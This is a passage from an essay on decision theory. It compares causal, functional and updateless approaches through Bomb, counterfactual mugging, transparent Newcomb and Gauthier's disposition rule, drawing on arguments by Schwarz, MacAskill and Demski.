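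In a reply to a reader, Schwarz also suggests measuring success by which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that measure, selfish users of CDT generally do better than selfish users of FDT. The woman facing blackmail, for example, loses $1 if she uses CDT and is ruined if she uses FDT. But this measure leaves out how a theory affects which problems its users face, so it favors CDT for much the same reason that the lifetime criterion favors FDT. He says he can't prove that his measure is better.

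Even someone who wants to build a successful agent might not choose FDT, because she could change the agent's values instead. Schwarz imagines a woman and her clone who have been arrested. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish user of CDT confesses. If she cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she wants to minimize their total sentence.

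| Her choice | Total if the clone stays silent | Total if the clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so she stays silent while still using CDT. Vengeful pride would similarly protect her from blackmailers, but nobody would infer that a selfish person has secretly wanted revenge all along. If the usefulness of building in a value doesn't show that someone already holds it, it is fair to ask why the usefulness of building in a decision theory should show what is rational.

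### Cooperating across the outcomes of a coin toss

Another commenter on MacAskill's critique objects that Guaranteed Payoffs prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across different outcomes of a coin toss. Suppose a good predictor offers to bet $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. If she loses, she can refuse to pay. If she wins, the predictor pays her only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. The policy of paying is worth

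0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay after losing, since by then paying is a certain loss of $1. The predictor foresees this, so the agent wins nothing when the coin favors her. This is a counterfactual mugging with small stakes, except that the agent knows about the bet before the toss.

The commenter says that judging FDT by the one case in which the predictor is wrong is like calling people fools for boarding a plane that crashed. Demski makes a similar comparison in his comments on MacAskill's draft, where he imagines a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor and complains that the bet no longer looks rational.

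These comparisons leave out that the agent in Bomb knows what is in the box and can still pay the $100. The passengers didn't know that the plane would crash, and the gambler can't take back her bet after the dice have fallen. The agent is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards anyway, because boarding was part of a good plan. The first commenter concedes that defenders of FDT still need to justify more convincingly taking everything into account instead of only what the agent's act will affect.

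Demski's more important reply is that the two sides disagree about what a decision problem is. For users of CDT and EDT, Bomb is a choice between burning to death and paying $100, and it would be the same choice if no predictor had ever existed. For users of FDT, the problem also includes the predictor and her error rate, so removing them would make it a very different problem. In a game tree of the whole story, taking Left is the plan with the highest expected payoff from the start. CDT recommends Right because it also requires the plan to be the best from each later branch onward, however unlikely the agent is to reach that branch.

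MacAskill objects to judging acts from the prior at all. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both kinds and found she prefers hummus. He thinks the prior would favor avocado. Demski answers that the best policy from the prior is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. If she was 60% confident that she would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado gives her the right sandwich 60% of the time, while choosing by taste gives her the right one every time. This answer works because nobody has predicted her choice. In Bomb, where the choice has been predicted, the best policy differs from the best act given what the agent knows.

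### Advice and design

Demski (2026) returns to the subject in the essay *Coherent Care*. He argues that we can't simply use one theory to judge which act is best and another to judge which policy is best, and he compares several views of what a decision theory is for.

Someone who treats decision theory as advice begins with what Demski calls a decision-point. It consists of the agent's state of mind, including her probabilities and utilities, and the acts open to her. For CDT, her state of mind must also include her beliefs about causes. On this view, a good theory gives her the best advice for that state of mind, however she came to be in it.

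Someone who treats decision theory as design asks how well a way of deciding would work if we built an agent that used it. Two definitions make this question precise.

- A decision procedure takes any decision-point and returns an act.
- A decision problem takes a whole decision procedure and returns a course of events and its utility, possibly with some randomness.

A problem can involve running the agent's decision procedure several times. In Newcomb's problem, it is run once when the predictor works out what the agent would do and again when the agent chooses. The problem can't depend on how the procedure works, which rules out problems that pay agents merely for using a particular theory. A good procedure gets a high average utility across a broad range of problems.

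### Which problems can test a procedure

Demski calls a decision problem calibrated for a procedure if the agent's probabilities match what happens to agents who use that procedure. The smoking lesion fails this test for CDT. In the usual story, 99% of smokers die of the cancer. But if all users of CDT smoke and half of them have the lesion, only half of them die. A user of CDT who believes the 99% figure applies to her is mistaken. Demski thinks it is unfair to misinform an agent and then blame her procedure for the result.

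Demski accepts the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because we can put any procedure into it and see what happens. Two-boxers will rarely see a full box, but when they do, it really is full. Whether the problem counts as calibrated depends on how strict we are about what the predictor imagines, and Demski considers two definitions.

Under observation calibration, the agent's probabilities must match what actually happens when she makes an observation, but a predictor may also consider what she would do after an observation that never occurs. Under subjective-state calibration, her probabilities must be right every time anyone consults her procedure, including when a predictor only imagines her. So when she seems to see a full box, she must allow that it may be imaginary.

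Under the stricter definition, users of CDT can take one box for the same reason they can follow ex ante optimal policies when they might be simulations. If the full box is imaginary, taking only that box causes the predictor to fill the real one.

Demski prefers observation calibration because it allows more decision problems. If we accept it and judge procedures by their average results, UDT is optimal, and he thinks it no longer helps to say that the two sides are asking different questions. He also argues that we can't tell whether advice is good from a decision-point alone, because the decision-point doesn't show whether someone who follows the advice could be in that position with those beliefs.

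This is a good reason to ask how an agent got into a situation before using it to criticize her theory. But it doesn't rule out Bomb. People who would take Left do face the bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, and when they see it, they are right about what is in the box. MacAskill can agree that the problem is calibrated and still deny that average results determine which act is rational. Demski has to assume that average results do determine this, which is close to what Gauthier was trying to prove.

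According to Demski, David Lewis wanted decision theory to give correct advice even to people who are slightly irrational, at least in their self-knowledge, and might not realize that they are the kind of person who smokes. A designer has less reason to plan for this, since nobody deliberately builds in a flaw. But Demski accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and he thinks a more realistic theory would address what they can learn instead of assuming that they are calibrated.

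### Agents whose decisions share a purpose

Demski's remaining argument starts from how we recognize agents in nature. Their parts normally work toward the same ends, as when a shark's skin helps it glide through water or an animal's heart pumps blood to the rest of its body. He concludes that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other, as CDT does when a woman wants to bind herself to a choice she will later want to avoid.

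One precise definition is that an agent is in conflict with herself if some change to her procedure would be better from the point of view of at least one of her decision-points and worse from none. This doesn't rule out paying the $100 in Bomb, because the agent who can see the bomb prefers Right, so changing her policy to Left would be worse from her point of view.

Demski doesn't claim that the argument always favors UDT. He suggests that an agent could care specifically about what happens in the real world, whichever world that is. She might then refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands tails without being in conflict with herself, because how the coin lands helps determine whose interests she should serve. He calls this idea unfinished.

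He also admits that UDT has a drawback that CDT and EDT don't. A user of CDT or EDT can work out what to do from her decision-point alone, but a user of UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't include. Suppose Omega's coin has landed tails and Omega asks the agent for $100. Her present beliefs about the coin are the same whether it was fair or had only a 1 in 200 chance of landing heads. The policy of paying was worth $4,950 if the coin was fair and −$49.50 if it was biased, so no procedure that uses only her present probabilities and options can be optimal in both cases.

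Demski thinks this drawback is small for agents who start with a prior, and larger for agents whose basic concepts change as they learn. He suggests including the prior in the agent's state of mind alongside her current beliefs. She would still need to know which prior to include and which mathematical facts it should contain.

### Which premise to give up

Bomb shows that three attractive claims conflict.

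1. The best theory to have is the one whose users do best in expectation, judged from the prior.
2. It is rational to act on the theory that is best to have.
3. It is irrational to choose an option when you are certain that another would be better for you.

The first claim favors a theory that recommends Left, the second makes it rational to follow that recommendation, and the third rules out following it. Parfit and MacAskill give up the second claim, so they have to accept that a person can know she would have done better if she had been irrational. Schwarz accepts this too, and also doubts that the first claim describes the right way to compare theories. Demski, Yudkowsky and Soares give up the third claim, so they have to say that the agent should take the box with the bomb in it.

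*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) proposes keeping much of FDT's practical advice without calling it a theory of rational choice. It treats keeping to an earlier plan as cooperating with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. A commenter on the essay thinks this concedes too much, because we shouldn't accept that people ought to force their future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a better account of rationality.

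Gauthier's 1994 rule is a compromise, although it is close to the past-benefit version that Parfit criticizes. Its test is whether acting on a disposition leaves the agent better off than if she had never had it. The table applies this rule to four problems, using as a baseline the result she would most likely have had without the disposition.

| Situation | If she acts on the disposition | If she had never had it | What the rule recommends |
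|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Take one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Bomb | Burns to death | −$100 | Take Right |

Many people will find these verdicts more plausible than those of either side, but the rule doesn't fully satisfy any of the three claims. Its users give up a guaranteed $1,000 when they leave the second box behind, and they still pay the $100 in nearly every case of Bomb. In Parfit's coconut case, a woman whose disposition once saved her life would have to act on it on the day the rescue party arrives, even though doing so would kill her.
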